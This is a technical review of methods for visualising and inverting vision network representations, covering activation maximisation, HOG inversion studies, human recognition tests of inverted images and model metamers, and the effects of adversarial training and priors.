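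*Feature Accentuation* (2024) reports another success, with a method closer to inversion. The search starts from a photograph and raises the activation of a chosen unit, with a penalty on the distance between the image's code at some layer and the photograph's. The paper reports results on the path test, using Pearson correlation. Images made from noise again did badly, while the altered photographs were more similar to other photographs of the class than those photographs were to each other. A moderate penalty worked best. Without the penalty, the results drifted towards those of ordinary activation maximisation, even though the search started from a photograph. The paper also recommends searching over frequency components, so doing this can't be the whole reason the older method failed.

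*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) goes further and makes natural activations the goal of the search. For each channel in a few layers, it sorts the image's activations and matches them to the sorted activations of photographs. If a channel has the values 3, 1 and 2 at three positions, and the sorted values for the photographs are 0, 4 and 9, the targets for the three positions are 9, 0 and 4. The image must therefore contain as much strong activity as a photograph, but the activity can be anywhere. This discourages the repeated patterns that are common in activation maximisation. It also makes the path test less useful as an independent check, because the search already optimises something similar.

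Reproducing the activity that photographs produce in a network can give a misleading picture of what a unit detects. Görgün and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects birds' beaks. Many photographs of birds also contain grass, so an image that reproduces all the activity those photographs produce will tend to include grass, even if the unit ignores it. They therefore weight each activation by its estimated contribution to the unit. Geirhos and colleagues give the opposite case, a unit that responds only to grass in a network whose training photographs all show cows on grass. A realistic synthetic image of a cow on grass would pass the path test, but a viewer would probably conclude that the unit detects cows. Geirhos and colleagues therefore treat the test as necessary but not sufficient.

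### How much does a maximum reveal?

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead, with little or no effect on its accuracy on photographs. Their theoretical results concern a more basic limit that applies even to unaltered networks. Activation maximisation finds the input at which a function is largest, but we can infer very little about the function's other values from that.

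Take two functions of one variable:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{1+x^2},\qquad g(x)=\frac{1}{1+100x^2}$$

| x | f(x) | g(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

The functions f and g both have their maximum at 0 and differ everywhere else. If they were units in a network, a perfect search would return the same image for both, even though f responds strongly to a wide range of inputs and g to a narrow range.

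In the proof, the user has more information than this. The user knows exactly which inputs give the function's largest and smallest values, and what those values are. All inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1, and the user may apply any rule to predict the output for a new input.

Suppose the maximum is 1, at x = 0, and the minimum is 0, at x = 1. One function with these properties stays at 1 until x = 0.5 and then falls in a straight line to 0. Another falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 0.5 and stays there. At x = 0.5 the right answer is 1 for the first function and 0 for the second, but the user has the same information about both and must give the same prediction. The safest prediction is 0.5, which is wrong by half the range either way. Always guessing the midpoint of the range, without looking at the images, has the same worst-case error. (A slight slope on the flat parts would make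 each maximum and minimum unique without changing the argument.)

Geirhos and colleagues show that a similar pair exists for nearly every function in several broad classes. Knowing that the function is a neural network doesn't help, because a ReLU network can compute both functions in the example exactly. In the table, an affine function is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

| What the user knows about the function | Can the user predict its value, even roughly? | Can the user tell whether a value is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
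|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no | no |
| It is a neural network, trained or not | no | no |
| It is piecewise affine | no | no |
| It is monotonic (never changes direction) | no | no |
| It is convex (curves only upwards) | no | no |
| Its slope has a known limit | no | only if the limit is small |
| It is affine, with several inputs | no | no |
| It is affine, with one input | exactly | yes |
| It is constant | exactly | yes |

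"No" means that no rule can guarantee a good prediction. For convex functions, the guaranteed error may be smaller, but the proof shows that it can't be less than a quarter of the range.

The result for affine functions with several inputs is surprising, because they are so simple. Consider two units that each look at two pixels:

$$u=0.9x_1-0.1x_2+0.1,\qquad v=0.1x_1-0.9x_2+0.9$$

Both u and v are largest, at 1, for the image (1, 0) and smallest, at 0, for (0, 1). But for the all-white image (1, 1), u is 0.9 and v is 0.1. The search pushes every pixel to its limit, so the image shows the sign of each weight but not its size. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularising the search could help. If the search penalises squared pixel values instead of setting hard limits, the best image for a weighted sum is proportional to the weights. Such a prior can therefore make a synthetic image more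 informative about a unit, at least in this simple case.

These worst-case results show that almost any function has a misleading counterpart, but not that training is likely to produce one. Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open, and the theorems are compatible with experiments in which people use synthetic images to predict activations better than chance. The argument also applies to the photographs that excite a unit most. These would pass the path test because they are photographs, but they too reveal only the top of the function's range.

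### What carries over to inversion

Geirhos and colleagues did not test inversions, so applying their results to inversion requires some inference.

A pre-image that matches exactly at one layer also matches at all later layers, so it automatically passes the path test from the matched layer onwards. An approximate match should also do well at the matched layer, since under Mahendran and Vedaldi's 2016 formula, an error of 20% means the cosine similarity between the two codes is at least 0.89. However, later layers can amplify the remaining difference.

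Activations in the earlier layers generally still differ, as Feather and colleagues observed. In the two-pixel example, (0, 2) is a perfect pre-image for the reference image (2, 0). If an earlier layer passed on the two pixels unchanged, the correlation between the two images' activations in that layer would be −1.

The network might therefore process an inversion of fc8 much like the images that Geirhos and colleagues tested, with low similarity to photographs in the early and middle layers and high similarity at the end. An inversion of the second or third layer passes through few earlier layers where its processing could differ from a photograph's, so the problem should get worse with depth.

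An unnatural path through the network undermines claims about how the network arrives at a code, but not claims about invariance, which depend only on whether the codes match. For example, the fc7 pictures with several copies of a spoonbill might suggest that fc7 combines evidence from middle-layer units that detect heads and legs. To support this, one would need to check that the drawn heads excite the same middle-layer units as the photographed head. A position-by-position comparison would fail simply because the heads have moved, so it would be better to compare each channel's sorted activations, as Görgün and colleagues do.

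A reasonable standard is that, in the layers below the matched one, the pre-image's activations should resemble those of the reference image about as closely as the activations of other photographs of the same class do. The pre-image should not have to match the reference at every layer, because a match at the first layer would hide the invariances of deeper ones. Repeating the test with different priors would show whether a prior makes the network process the pre-image more like a photograph or only makes the image easier for people to interpret.

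A similar limit applies to inversion, although the theorems do not cover it directly because they concern images that maximise or minimise a function, not images that share a code. Suppose that one network adds the two pixels of any image, with no negative values allowed. Another adds them only if the total is at most 2, and otherwise outputs 10 plus the left pixel. For the reference image (2, 0), both networks give the code 2, and in both the pre-images are all images whose pixels add up to 2, so no number of inversions of that image could distinguish the networks. For (3, 1), however, the first network's output is unchanged as long as the total stays at 4, while the second's is unchanged as long as the left pixel stays at 3. The sudden switch is unrealistic, but a steep slope would have much the same effect. Even a complete set of pre-images of one photograph's code therefore shows only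 which changes to that photograph leave the layer's output the same, and these may differ for the next photograph.

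## Can people understand inverted images?

A pre-image can match its code closely and still make no sense to a viewer, so researchers have also tested inversions on people. Vondrick and colleagues asked people to name the object in HOG inversions, so answers could be marked right or wrong. Mahendran and Vedaldi asked for a subjective judgement of which of two AlexNet inversions was easier to understand.

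### Naming objects from HOG

*Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection* first reported the naming study, and *Visualizing Object Detection Features* reports it again with the same figures. Vondrick and colleagues took 2,000 windows, which are crops around single objects, from the PASCAL VOC 2011 photograph collection, whose objects fall into 20 categories such as sheep, sofa and train. Online workers looked at an inversion of a window's HOG code and picked one of the 20 categories. Three workers judged each window, and all workers first had to pass a training course and an exam.

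The inversions came from four methods. Three of them, paired dictionaries (HOGgles), direct optimisation and exemplar averaging, have already been compared on pixel accuracy. The fourth, ridge regression, estimates the most likely image with a single matrix multiplication. Its pictures are blurry because HOG is insensitive to small shifts and the estimate averages over them. Some workers saw the standard HOG diagram instead of an inversion. This diagram draws the edge directions in each cell as short white strokes on black.

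| Picture | Named correctly | Pixel correlation with photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Paired dictionaries | 38.3% | 0.637 |
| Direct optimisation | 35.5% | 0.620 |
| Exemplar averaging | 28.2% | 0.671 |
| Ridge regression | 25.8% | 0.656 |
| Standard diagram, online workers | 19.1% | – |
| Standard diagram, PhD students | 23.3% | – |

Chance accuracy is 5%. The percentages average all categories with equal weight, so someone who answered "person" every time would get every person right and everything else wrong, and would still average 5%. Guessing habits can, however, inflate the results for single categories. With paired dictionaries, workers recognised 67.6% of the people, but some of that may come from a readiness to see people everywhere. Vondrick and colleagues remark, about another experiment, that humans tend to be good at "fabricating people in abstract drawings".

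The PhD students worked on computer vision at MIT, and Vondrick and colleagues treated them as experts on HOG. They read the diagram slightly better than the online workers did, but worse than those workers read any of the inversions. The students identified no sheep or sofas from the diagram. Online workers recognised bicycles more often from the diagram (40.5%) than from the best inversion method (36.2%), probably because wheels produce a distinctive ring of strokes.

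So people clearly did better with inversions than with the diagram, although even with the best method they were wrong more than 60% of the time. The order of the top two methods is much less certain. Vondrick and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the gap of 2.8 percentage points, and paired dictionaries did better in only 11 of the 20 categories. Direct optimisation did better on five of the six animals, including cats (38.1% against 19.9%), so a collection with more animals and less furniture might have reversed the order.

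### Pixel accuracy ranks the methods differently

The two methods with the highest pixel correlations had the lowest naming accuracy of the four. This was clearest for chairs, where exemplar averaging had the highest pixel correlation (0.660) but people named only 9.9% of its images, compared with 38.6% for paired dictionaries. Pixel correlation mostly measures whether light and dark areas are in roughly the right places. A blurry picture can meet that standard without showing the thin legs and back that make something look like a chair.

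The set-up also put exemplar averaging at a disadvantage. Vondrick and colleagues removed the object's own category from the photographs that this method averages, so its picture of a chair was made from photographs of other objects. This sensibly kept the method from retrieving the answer, but they describe no such exclusion for paired dictionaries. People might name objects more accurately from exemplar averaging's pictures if the method had access to every category.

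Pixel accuracy is no better at predicting which categories people can name. With paired dictionaries, cats had the highest pixel correlation (0.705) but nearly the lowest naming accuracy. Buses had the second-lowest correlation (0.585), yet people named 54.9% of them. Over all 20 categories, the published figures give a rank correlation of about −0.26 between pixel accuracy and naming accuracy.

### Do people and detectors fail for the same reason?

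Vondrick and colleagues also compared people with a detector, a program that finds objects using HOG. People tended to be better at naming inversions from categories that the detector found easily, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The researchers concluded that humans can predict the performance of detectors just by looking at the inversions.

That overstates the result, since nobody in the study predicted anything. The participants named objects, and the researchers compared their scores with the detector's afterwards. With only 20 categories, a simpler explanation is that some objects are easy for almost any person or detector to recognise. Televisions, for example, have a more consistent outline across photographs than potted plants do. Consistent with this, the published scores give a rank correlation of about 0.62 between naming from the standard diagram and naming from paired dictionaries,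 even though people read the diagram badly.

The correlation also can't show that people and the detector succeed on the same images. Suppose both recognise half of all horses, but people recognise the ones seen from the side and the detector recognises the ones seen from the front. They would have the same score for horses without recognising any of the same images.

A second experiment compared people and the detector on the same windows. For each of a few categories, Vondrick and colleagues collected about 5,000 windows that the detector had scored highly, only about 20% of which contained the object. For each window, 25 people looked at the inversion and said whether the object was there, and the share of yes answers became the window's score. Ranking the windows by this score worked as well as the detector's own ranking for cars, slightly better for chairs and slightly worse for the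 person category. The detector seemed to have the most room for improvement on cats.

When participants saw the original photographs of the supposed chairs instead, they were almost always right. Vondrick and colleagues took the gap between the two results as a measure of the information that HOG discards. But participants had seen pictures made from the HOG code, so the gap also includes whatever the inversion lost. That loss may be large, since HOGgles matched HOG codes poorly in Mahendran and Vedaldi's tests, and Vondrick and colleagues recovered finer detail with a method that builds up the picture from triangles over several days. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* makes a similar point about the class scores of deep networks, attributing the poor results of earlier attempts to weak inversion methods rather than missing information.

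The most persuasive use of HOGgles doesn't depend on this gap. Vondrick and colleagues inverted windows in which the detector had wrongly found an object, including a patch of water classified as a car. In the inversions, the mistakes looked like real cars, chairs and people. The dictionary could hardly have produced the car by itself, because the original method inverts small blocks of 5 × 5 HOG cells separately and averages them where they overlap. The dictionary can supply a plausible edge or corner, but the arrangement of edges into a car has to come mainly from the code.

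These results all concern HOG and may not carry over to deep networks. HOG keeps edges in a grid, so its inversions look a little like rough sketches. Deep layers lose much of the arrangement, and viewers would face a different problem with the fc7 pictures that show several copies of a spoonbill. But unlike HOG, a classifier's deep layers are trained to separate categories, so the category might be easier to recover from their inversions. Vondrick and colleagues showed inversions of AlexNet's pool5 layer but did not test them on people.

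### Which inversion do people prefer?

Mahendran and Vedaldi asked 13 people to compare inverted images from AlexNet. They inverted 25 ImageNet photographs from four layers (pool1, relu3, pool5 and fc8) with no prior, a weak prior (C = 100) and a strong prior (C = 1). Each person repeatedly saw two inversions of the same photograph from the same layer, made with different prior settings, and chose the one whose content was easier to understand. The participants were unfamiliar with this research or with computer vision altogether. Mahendran and Vedaldi randomised the order of the images and layers and discarded each person's first five votes as practice.

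They concluded that some regularisation always improves interpretability, and that a strong prior is highly desirable for very deep layers. This helped them justify using C = 1 for the pictures from AlexNet's fully connected layers, although the study included only one of these layers, fc8.

The results appear only in a figure, which plots how often people chose each setting over the other two, combining both comparisons into one number. For example, if people chose the weak prior over no prior 95% of the time, but over the strong prior only 30% of the time, the weak prior would score 62.5%. It would look popular even though people usually preferred the strong prior.

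Thirteen people are enough to detect a very large effect but too few to detect a subtle one. The difference between an image full of static and a smoothed one may well be large enough. If each person's overall preference between two settings counts as one vote, at least 11 of the 13 would have to agree for the result to be significant at the 5% level in an ordinary test. The paper doesn't report how many votes each person cast, but more votes from the same 13 people would not make them more representative of other viewers.

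The study also didn't test C = 300 for pool1 and relu3, the setting Mahendran and Vedaldi used for their published pictures of those layers. We therefore don't know whether viewers would have liked those pictures more or less than the ones with C = 100.

Participants could also come to recognise the photographs as they went along. Inversions of pool1 are almost photographic, so someone who had already seen one of a particular dog might easily recognise the same dog in a murky inversion from fc8. Randomising the order stops this from systematically favouring one setting, but the votes may not reflect how legible a deep inversion is to someone who has not seen the dog before.

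### Preference, naming and faithfulness

Even a large, flawless preference study would not show that people understand the layer. If one of the two pictures were an ordinary photograph of a different dog, people would probably choose it nearly every time, even though it would reveal nothing about the code.

Naming is a better test, but someone can also name the object correctly and be wrong about what the layer keeps. Suppose a layer records orange fur and pointed ears, but not whether the animal is a fox or a Shiba Inu, a dog that looks rather like a fox. The photograph shows a fox, and three different priors give three pictures that all match the code.

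| Picture | Would viewers like it? | Would they name the animal? | What would they think the layer records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murky orange animal with pointed ears | no | only by guessing | colour and ears (right) |
| Clear fox | yes | yes | the species (wrong) |
| Clear Shiba Inu | yes | no | the species (wrong) |

The picture that viewers like least is the most faithful one, meaning that it leads them to correct beliefs about the layer. The clear picture of a fox does best on preference and naming, but it misleads viewers about the layer.

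This kind of lucky success averages out over many photographs. If half of the photographs with such codes show foxes, a method that always draws a fox will be right half the time, no better than guessing from the murky picture. When a method makes a picture from the code alone, its prior can make information from the code easier to see, but it can't add information about which category the photograph belonged to. Naming accuracy well above chance is therefore good evidence that the code contains information about the category, whatever the prior, but not that it contains details such as the whiskers.

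Low accuracy is harder to interpret. The code may lack the information, the search may have failed to find an image that matches the code, or the image may contain the information in a form that people can't use.

### Later tests with people

*Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* tested inversions of the layer before the output, made without a prior. Nanda and colleagues showed online workers an inversion, its reference photograph and the noise the search started from, and asked whether the inversion looked more like the photograph or the noise. Each survey used 100 images and three workers. The table gives the results for networks trained on ImageNet.

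| Network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0% | 93.2% |
| ResNet50 | 5.3% | 99.5% |
| VGG16 | 0% | 95.5% |

Each percentage is the share of inversions that workers judged closer to the photograph. Random answers would give 50%, so scores near zero mean that people consistently saw the inversions of standard networks as noise.

In a second task, workers matched each inversion to one of three photographs, so chance was about 33%. They scored 33–38% for the standard networks and 92–99% for the adversarially trained ones. Without a prior, inversions of a standard network's last layers contained almost nothing that these viewers could use. This is stronger evidence than a stated preference, because the answers could be wrong. But both tasks measure likeness to the photograph, and people can match a picture by its colours without recognising anything in it.

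Nanda and colleagues also tested how much a prior changes the outcome, using LPIPS, a computed measure of visual similarity, instead of workers. For the standard ResNet50, a prior that favours natural-looking images raised the share closer to the photograph from 0% to about 16%. They argue that such priors make a network's invariances look more human than they are. That seems likely, but LPIPS is a rough substitute for people. For the adversarially trained ResNet50 in the table, it gave a share of 54%, compared with 99.5% from the workers. LPIPS separated standard from adversarially trained networks, as the workers did, but among the adversarially trained networks it ranked VGG16 above ResNet50, which the workers did not.

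*Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images* (2023) gives another reason for caution. For 14 networks, it compares automatic measures with human judgements of how much private information reconstructed images reveal. The Kendall correlation, which compares the order of every pair of networks, was 0.40 for LPIPS. Ignoring ties, LPIPS ordered about 70% of the pairs the same way people did, where 50% would be chance. The best measure, FID, reached 0.56, or about 78%. Recognising private content is a different task from understanding a layer, but both depend on what people see in a reconstruction.

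Several studies of unit and class visualisations use methods that a study of inversions could borrow. Görgün and colleagues gave 58 people three increasingly difficult tasks: rating how well a picture fitted a given word, rating how well pictures of an inner unit fitted the photographs that excite it, and describing a picture in their own words. Görgün and colleagues point out that the first task gives away the answer, because people who have read "candle" will look for a candle. For the third, they used a language model to measure how close each description was to the hidden class name. Their method did best on all three tasks. But this score measures whether people recognise the class, so a convincing but invented background would not lower it.

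*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a pilot study in which four people and two AI models wrote free descriptions of sets of four generated images, without knowing which method had made the images. They also rated each set's clarity from 1 to 4. The study measured how similar the descriptions were to each other, which is useful when nobody knows the right answer. However, all six raters could agree on a detail that the image generator had added, such as an eye.

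Researchers who produce inversions don't always test them on people. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents inversions made with a method called MACO, but its experiment with people used only visualisations of output units.

### How to test understanding of deep inversions

A better study would ask people about the photograph and about the layer separately. It would encode a few hundred photographs at a deep layer of a convolutional network, then invert each code with no prior, a weak smoothness prior, a strong smoothness prior and a learned prior. Each participant should see only one version of any photograph, so that seeing a clear inversion can't help them interpret an unclear one.

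Participants would first describe the picture freely and then choose from a list of similar categories, such as fox, wolf and several breeds of dog. The free description avoids suggesting an answer, and the list makes answers easy to score. Participants would also say how confident they were, because a sharp picture that makes people certain of something false does more harm than a vague one that leaves them unsure. Vondrick and colleagues let workers mark an answer as "not confident" but report no results for this option.

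Participants would next judge whether the layer's code records the animal's colour, which way it faces, and how many heads it has. For each property, they would give a probability p that the code records it. The score could be (p − o)², where o is 1 if the code records the property and 0 if not, so lower is better.

A coloured inversion of HOG shows why these questions need their own score. HOG doesn't record colour, but someone who sees a green lawn in the inversion may say with 90% confidence that it does, which scores 0.81. Someone who sees a greyscale version may have no idea and answer 50%, which gets a better score of 0.25. The first person would do better if asked the colour of the lawn in the photograph, despite having learned something false about HOG.

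To score these answers, the researchers would have to determine what the code contains without looking at inversions. They could recolour or mirror the animal in the photograph and measure how much the code changes. They could also train a simple classifier to identify the property from the codes of many photographs, then test it on new ones. Both tests are needed because a property can be present but weak, as colour seems to be in AlexNet's deep layers. The researchers would therefore have to decide in advance how strongly a code must respond to a property before it counts as recorded.

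The study would also need a control for what people assume before they see any images. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes one for a task in which people use example images to work out what a unit responds to. The control replaces the informative examples with images that carry almost no information about the unit. If the task measures only understanding, people should then fall to chance. Here, some participants could see inversions of the wrong photograph's code from a different layer. If they answered questions about the layer being tested as well as participants who saw the right inversions, the second group would have learned nothing from those inversions.

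With these measures, one could test whether a stronger prior improves naming while making people's beliefs about the layer less accurate. The study would have to be much larger than the one in 2016. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in naming accuracy from 35% to 40%, it would need about 1,500 independent answers for each prior. In practice it would need more, because answers from the same person or about the same photograph are not independent.

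## Can people recognise images that a network treats as equivalent?

A layer treats two images as equivalent when it computes the same code from both. If people recognise one of the images but not the other, the layer is ignoring differences that matter to them. Feather and colleagues tested this in 2023 by showing people their model metamers, made from noise without a prior, and asking what each one depicted.

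All the metamers had already met Feather and colleagues' criteria for a close match. An unrecognisable one therefore counts against the idea that the network and people ignore the same things, rather than against the inversion method, as it usually would.

### The recognition test

Feather and colleagues made the metamers from 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 from each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bicycle, clock and truck. They matched each photograph's code at successive stages of a network, from the first layers to the class scores. In each trial, a participant saw one image for 300 milliseconds, then a patch of visual noise, and then chose from 16 icons. Guessing would give 6.25% correct.

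Each participant saw only one version of any photograph. Online workers first had to get at least 7 of 12 trial images right. The analysis also left out anyone who missed more than one of 16 easy trials that showed a category's icon. That left 270 people across 12 experiments, or about 20 in each. On ordinary photographs they did at least as well as participants in an earlier laboratory version, who got 89% right.

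Feather and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the object in a metamer, not whether the metamer looked identical to its photograph, which is what vision scientists traditionally mean by the word. People notice many differences that have nothing to do with what an object is, while most of these networks learn only one task, so a network could reproduce human object recognition and still fail the stricter test. Any network that fails the recognition test would also fail the stricter one, because someone who can't see a dog in an image can tell it apart from a photograph of a dog.

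### Recognition falls with depth

The first experiment tested 22 people on metamers from five standard networks trained on ImageNet. They easily recognised metamers from the early stages, which look much like the photographs. Recognition fell from stage to stage and was near chance at the last ones, while the networks still classified the same images as well as they classified photographs. Feather and colleagues also tested 21 people on metamers from five networks trained on larger datasets, and recognition again fell at later stages.

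Many of the metamers from late stages look like static, and people's answers to them were close to random. Feather and colleagues split participants into two halves and compared which categories each half confused. If metamers of dogs had tended to look like bears, both halves would have made that mistake. They found no reliable pattern of confusions for the late stages.

The codes matched well and the network put the metamers in the right category, so neither a failed search nor missing information explains these low scores. A late code can therefore contain plenty of information about the category even when an inversion made without a prior is unrecognisable.

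Recognition also approached chance at the end of networks trained without category labels. This suggests that learning from labelled photographs, which is not how animals learn to see, does not fully explain the result. Feather and colleagues tested four of these self-supervised networks, three built on ResNet50 and one on AlexNet. Such networks are trained to give similar codes to different crops of one photograph and, in most cases, different codes to different photographs. Some had more recognisable metamers at intermediate stages than comparable networks trained with labels.

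Another possible reason the metamers are hard to recognise is that standard networks tend to judge objects by texture more than by shape. Training on stylised images, which make texture a poor guide to the category, reduces this tendency. But in a test with 21 participants, metamers from a ResNet50 and an AlexNet trained this way were as hard to recognise as those from the standard networks.

### How adversarial training changes the metamers

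An adversarial example is a photograph with a change that is too small for people to notice but makes a network give the wrong answer. In adversarial training, a network learns from these altered photographs.

1. Take a training photograph whose class is known.
2. Find a small change that moves the network's answer away from that class.
3. Adjust the weights so that the network gives the right class for the altered photograph.

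It wasn't obvious that adversarial training would make a network's metamers easier for people to recognise. The training makes a network ignore small changes that people also ignore, but metamers differ from the original image in large ways that people notice.

A toy network shows one way the two might be connected. Its code is the single number a + wb, where a measures how much an image looks like a fox, b is the strength of a fine pattern that people can't see when it is weak, and w is the weight the network gives to that pattern. A photograph of a fox has a = 10 and b = 0, so the target code is 10. The search starts from an image with neither fox nor pattern, and gradient descent changes a and b in the ratio 1 to w.

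| Weight w | Result without a prior | Result with a penalty on b² |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | a = 0.02, b = 0.5 | a = 10, b = 0 |
| 1 | a = 5, b = 5 | a = 10, b = 0 |
| 0 | a = 10, b = 0 | a = 10, b = 0 |

Every image in the table matches the target code. With w = 20, the search reaches the target with an image that contains a faint pattern and almost no fox. The large weight also makes the network easy to fool, since adding a pattern of −0.5 to the fox photograph lowers its score from 10 to 0. Adversarial training should therefore reduce w, and the image found by the next search will then need to contain more of the fox.

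Feather and colleagues tested five adversarially trained versions of ResNet50 and AlexNet, in two experiments with 20 people each. In every case, people recognised the metamers better than those of the standard network. Training on photographs with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. Metamers from late layers were still harder to recognise than photographs, and the scores somewhat overstate how recognisable they were. With only 16 categories to choose from, a person can beat chance on a badly distorted image, for instance by picking "boat" because the lower half is blue.

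An earlier paper, *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, showed that adversarially trained networks can be approximately inverted without a smoothness penalty, even for images unlike the training photographs. It suggests that two images may need similar content to have similar codes in these networks.

*Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (2020) presents this as surprising, because a robust network should discard more detail than a standard one. Its explanation is that the code can retain information about the image that the classifier cannot access. If so, a viewer may see details in an inversion that do not affect the network's decision.

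Robustness, which the title of the earlier paper calls a prior, is a different kind of prior from total variation. A smoothness penalty changes only the search, whereas adversarial training changes the network, so the clear pictures it produces show a different network's code. In the table, the clean fox obtained with w = 0 is not evidence about the network with w = 20. Inverting a robust ResNet50 therefore doesn't show what a standard one keeps.

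### A direct test of the smoothness prior

Feather and colleagues also tested whether a prior could have the same effect. They added the total variation and range penalties from Mahendran and Vedaldi's 2014 paper to the search, made metamers from a standard AlexNet, and showed them to 20 people alongside metamers from an adversarially trained network.

They tested the prior fairly. As in the 2014 paper, they gave total variation more weight at deeper layers. They chose the range penalty's weight by eye to make the images as recognisable as possible. Because the penalties kept the images rather grey, they also tried a version with an initial step size 16 times larger.

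The prior clearly made the metamers more recognisable. With either step size, though, people still recognised them less well than the adversarially trained network's metamers, which were made without a prior, and far less well than photographs. The improvement in legibility that Mahendran and Vedaldi's participants reported in 2016 was probably real, since a similar prior also helps people answer correctly. But it was limited, and the metamers made with the prior tended to match the code less closely.

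Smoothing works better in the toy network, where a penalty on the fine pattern restores the whole fox, than in AlexNet, where it left the pictures hard to recognise. Fine static therefore can't be the only problem in AlexNet. The network may also be insensitive to changes in larger structures, such as the positions of an animal's parts, or the search may reach a poor image when a better one exists. A different prior might help more. Ulyanov and colleagues got much clearer pictures from the same layers with an untrained convolutional generator, but Feather and colleagues tested neither that prior nor one learned from photographs.

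### Robustness does not predict recognition

Across 26 vision networks, those more robust to adversarial examples tended to have final-stage metamers that people recognised more easily (correlation 0.73). This would be expected if robustness made metamers recognisable, but most of the correlation came from the difference between adversarially trained networks and the rest. The adversarially trained networks were more robust, and their metamers were easier to recognise.

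Feather and colleagues then examined 25 adversarially trained networks that differed widely in robustness and found a correlation of 0.31, which was not statistically significant. With so few networks, a rough calculation puts the plausible range at about −0.1 to 0.6. The relationship could therefore be moderate, but not as strong as the first correlation.

A comparison of two modified AlexNets shows the difference more directly. One starts with fixed filters modelled on the primate visual cortex and was trained with noise added to their responses. The other blurs its signals before downsampling them. The two were about equally robust, but the blurring network's metamers were much more recognisable, especially those from intermediate stages.

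The reason is probably aliasing, in which a fine pattern becomes indistinguishable from something else after sampling. If a layer keeps every second value of the row 0, 10, 0, 10, it gets 0, 0, as it would from a blank row. Averaging neighbours first gives 5, 5 for the striped row and 0, 0 for the blank one, so the rows remain distinct. Downsampling without this averaging creates an invariance that people don't share. Fixing it barely helped at the final stages, where other invariances must be responsible.

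*Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* also shows that adversarial training does not always make a network's inversions look like the original photograph to people. Nanda and colleagues trained four networks adversarially on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, using changes of the same size for all four. When people compared the inversions with the photograph and the starting noise, they chose the photograph 96% of the time for ResNet18, 99% for DenseNet121 and 82% for InceptionV3, but only 39% for VGG16.

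### Do other networks recognise the metamers?

A metamer that people can't recognise might reveal something that all networks ignore, or that only one network ignores. To find out which, Feather and colleagues tested each vision network's metamers on all the other networks and calculated how often, on average, these networks chose the correct category out of 16.

Like people, other networks generally failed to recognise metamers generated from late layers of a standard ResNet50. This suggests that the invariances are specific to the network that produced the metamers, because networks that shared them would have recognised the images. Feather and colleagues call such invariances idiosyncratic.

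Across 219 stages of various networks, the metamers that people recognised best were also recognised best by other networks. Depth alone would produce some of this agreement, because early metamers look like photographs and many late ones look like static. Comparisons between networks with the same architecture are more informative. Metamers from adversarially trained ResNet50s were easier for both people and other networks to recognise, as were intermediate metamers from the AlexNet with less aliasing. Adversarial training and reduced aliasing therefore appear to remove invariances peculiar to individual networks. If they had replaced these invariances with new peculiar ones, other networks would still have failed to recognise the metamers.

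Because of this agreement, researchers could also run metamers through a set of other networks to find the ones people are unlikely to recognise, and keep human experiments for the interesting cases.

People might also have their own idiosyncratic invariances, in which case the networks would not be so different from us. Nobody can check this yet, because the search needs access to every response in the system. Feather and colleagues reply that several modifications greatly reduced these invariances in networks, so a system can recognise objects without them.

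### Matching several networks at once

If each network has invariances of its own, an image that matches the codes of several networks at once should avoid most of them. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. Their search ran for 40,000 steps, cycling through the networks and taking ten steps towards each one's code at a time. They matched codes at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth.

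They evaluated the results with image-quality measures and about 25 networks that were not used in the search. These networks' average accuracy was 48% for the early stage, 55% for the middle stage and 42% for the late stage. In most previous experiments, late-stage accuracy was under 20%. The early-stage accuracy is surprisingly low, because an image that matches early codes well should look almost like a photograph. Most of the images still contained some noise, which may have reduced the networks' accuracy.

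The benefit depended on the type of network. Late metamers remained recognisable for four convolutional networks and for a group of adversarially trained ones. Those from a group of standard vision transformers looked unnatural and were unrecognisable. Those from robust transformers looked remarkably natural, but other networks often misclassified them. An image can therefore look realistic without being recognisable, even when no generator adds the realism.

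Lukas and colleagues describe some of these images as recognisable to humans, but did not test this with participants. Feather and colleagues' data show a link between human and network recognition of metamers, which makes the claim plausible. However, each of those metamers was generated from a single network, and the link may be weaker for images generated from several networks at once.

When a search matches several networks' codes at once, a clear picture shows what the codes contain together, which may be much more than any one of them contains. Suppose one network records the sum of two pixels and another records only the left pixel. If the reference image is (2, 0), any image whose pixels add up to 2 matches the first code, and any image whose left pixel is 2 matches the second. Only (2, 0) matches both, so the joint search recovers the reference image perfectly, although neither code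 determines it alone.

### Letting people steer the search

All these methods involve finding images that a network treats as equivalent and then asking people about them. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026; first posted as a preprint in 2025) starts from a photograph and uses people's answers to decide how far to change it. The network supplies only the directions of change.

Kamao and colleagues used an adversarially trained ResNet50. At an early, a middle and a late layer, they computed a Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of filters responds together, regardless of where in the image this happens. They used the matrices of 1,000 photographs to find the main ways in which photographs differ, and took three of these per layer as directions.

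In each trial, a participant saw the photograph and a changed version in random order, then saw one of them again and said which of the two it was. Two correct answers in a row made the next change smaller, and a mistake made it larger. This procedure settles at the size of change that people detect about 71% of the time. Eight people took part, and each did 25 trials in each of 54 conditions.

Changes based on the early layer had to be larger than those based on the later layers before people noticed them, whether the researchers measured the change in the network's units, as contrast, or with perceptual measures such as LPIPS. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the early layer is less well aligned with human vision than the later ones.

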